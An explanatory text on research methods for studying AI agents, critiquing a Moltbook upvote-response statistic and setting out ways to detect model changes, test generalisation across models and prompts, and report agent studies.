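One study divides the number of posts an agent made after its top-voted post by its total number of posts, and treats a ratio above 0.5 as a sign that the agent became more active after that reward. But the ratio doesn't account for how much time came before and after the top-voted post. Suppose an agent posts twice a day for 20 days and its fifth post gets the most votes. Its ratio is 35 ÷ 40, or 0.875, although it never changed its pace.

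Top-voted posts might come early for several reasons. Activity on Moltbook collapsed in February, so early posts probably had more readers. Half of the roughly 45,000 agents in the analysis had a karma score (a running total of approval) of 5 or less, so many of them must have had several posts tied with equally few votes. Software that picks the first of the tied posts would push the ratio up.

Automated posts could have a larger effect. Posts that created or traded a token called mbc-20 made up 57.2% of the data, and agents published 356,389 of them on 9 February alone. An agent that got its best score on 5 February and then started publishing these posts would have a ratio close to 1. Unless Feng and colleagues excluded them, the ratio may partly measure which agents created or traded the token.

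Feng and colleagues also found that the ratio was higher for agents with more karma, and interpret this as a stronger response to rewards. Some of the pattern is arithmetic. If an agent makes *n* posts and the top one is equally likely to be any of them, the expected ratio is

(*n* − 1) ÷ 2*n*

This gives a ratio of 0 for an agent with one post, 0.25 for two posts and 0.45 for ten. Agents that post more have more chances to collect karma, so the ratio would tend to rise with karma even if no agent reacted to votes.

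A second finding was that agents' posts matched their stated personas less closely after their top-voted post. But Feng and colleagues also show that this match weakens over time, from an average similarity of 0.509 on an agent's first day to 0.476 over its first week, so posts made after any date would probably match less well than those before it. A fair test would compare the decline after the top-voted post with the decline after a randomly chosen post by the same agent.

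The samples also differ. The ratio covers only agents that received upvotes, about 31% of the 148,335 agents in *MoltNet*. *MoltNet*'s dataset is also probably missing many comments, because it contains 3.2 million for the whole month, while *Form Without Function* counted 2.2 million on the busiest day.

The two claims don't directly conflict. Votes could be nearly random, and therefore a poor measure of a post's quality, while agents still post more after receiving them. *MoltNet* doesn't provide good evidence that agents do post more, however. With Moltbook's permission, researchers could add an upvote to randomly chosen posts, then compare how much their authors post over the next week with how much agents whose posts weren't chosen do. Lev Muchnik and colleagues added random votes to comments on a news site in a 2013 experiment, though they were mainly studying how other readers voted.

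When an experiment isn't possible, researchers can repeat the analysis with each reasonable choice and report all the results. For example, they can use posts per day instead of total posts, and run the analysis with and without the token posts. They can also shuffle the votes among each agent's posts and recalculate the ratio. Any part of the ratio that still appears after shuffling can't be a response to votes.

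### When the agent changes

A company can update a model without telling its users, edit a system prompt or retire the model. *AI Behavioral Science* therefore describes findings about a proprietary model as observations of a changing system at a particular date. Even where the developer offers a fixed version, researchers should save the agent's exact instructions each time anyone edits them.

Researchers can detect unannounced changes to an agent by running the same test cases throughout the study. For example, the shop's researcher could save 200 old complaints and run them through a copy of the agent every week, with the same memory files and simulated tools each time.

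| Chats with an early refund offer (invented) | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live chats | 30% | 31% | 45% | 46% |
| The 200 saved complaints | 28% | 29% | 43% | 42% |

The saved complaints are the same every week, so the 14-point rise in their rate in week 3 (margin of error about 9 points) suggests that the agent changed. If the rate on the saved complaints had stayed at 29% while the live rate rose, a change in the customers would be the more likely cause. A small change could go unnoticed, because 200 cases give only a rough estimate.

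A change in score on a fixed set of cases can also be easy to misread. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou reported that GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had dropped from 97.6% in March to 2.4% in June, but every number in the test was prime. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor showed that the March version called almost every number prime and the June version almost none, so both versions were bad at the task and the model's usual guess had changed. A test set needs examples of both answers to distinguish a change in ability from a change in the usual guess.

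Once a developer retires a model, nobody can exactly repeat a study of it. *AI Behavioral Science* recommends also running studies on open-weight models, which anyone can download and keep unchanged. Other researchers can then repeat the procedure, but their results may not confirm the finding about the original model, because the open model may behave differently.

A successful repeat with the same model still doesn't show that the finding applies to other models. Suppose an agent breaks a rule in 20% of 10,000 runs, and the true rates of different models typically vary by 10 percentage points around their average (invented figures). With *m* models sharing the 10,000 runs equally, the standard error of the estimated average for models in general is about

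√(10² ÷ *m* + 0.4²) points

With 10,000 runs of one model, the uncertainty is about 10 points, almost all of it from not knowing how typical that model is. Splitting the same number of runs evenly across five models reduces it to about 4.5 points, provided the models are independent. Models trained on one another's output may share habits, and Hy3 has claimed to be Claude, which suggests that this can happen across companies.

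A finding may depend on how the prompt is worded. *AI Behavioral Science* recommends testing many paraphrases of a prompt and reporting how much the result varies, along with the number of runs and the full spread of responses. If an agent breaks a rule in 20% of runs with one wording and 3% with another, the difference is more informative than the average.

### What to report

Other researchers can check a finding only if they know what the study tested. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 checklist for medical trials of AI systems, already lists the system's version and how people handled its input among the details to report. A useful list for agents in the field would cover at least the following.

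| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Agent version and scaffold | Exact model identifier, scaffold version, tools, memory and sampling settings, with the date of every change |
| Instructions | Full text from the operator, the scaffold and the platform |
| Setting | Tasks, people, rules and other agents, and any clue that could reveal a test |
| Who could intervene | Everyone able to prompt, correct or stop the agent, including the researchers, and when they did |
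| Sampling rule | How the researchers chose agents, periods and records, and how many runs each model had |
| Coding accuracy | Definitions, agreement between coders and error rates for each behaviour |
| Exclusions | What the researchers left out and why, and the result with it included |
| Funding and access | Who paid, who supplied the records and who could block publication |

If an operator refuses to publish the agent's instructions, the researcher can publish a hash of the text so that anyone who later gets access can confirm it is the version the agent used. After an incident, the company often holds most of this information. In a Bloomberg columnist's article carried by Mint, Rowan Howard-Jones, who co-led the investigation of the agents on Tencent's cloud, said that companies could at least agree on a common set of facts to disclose.
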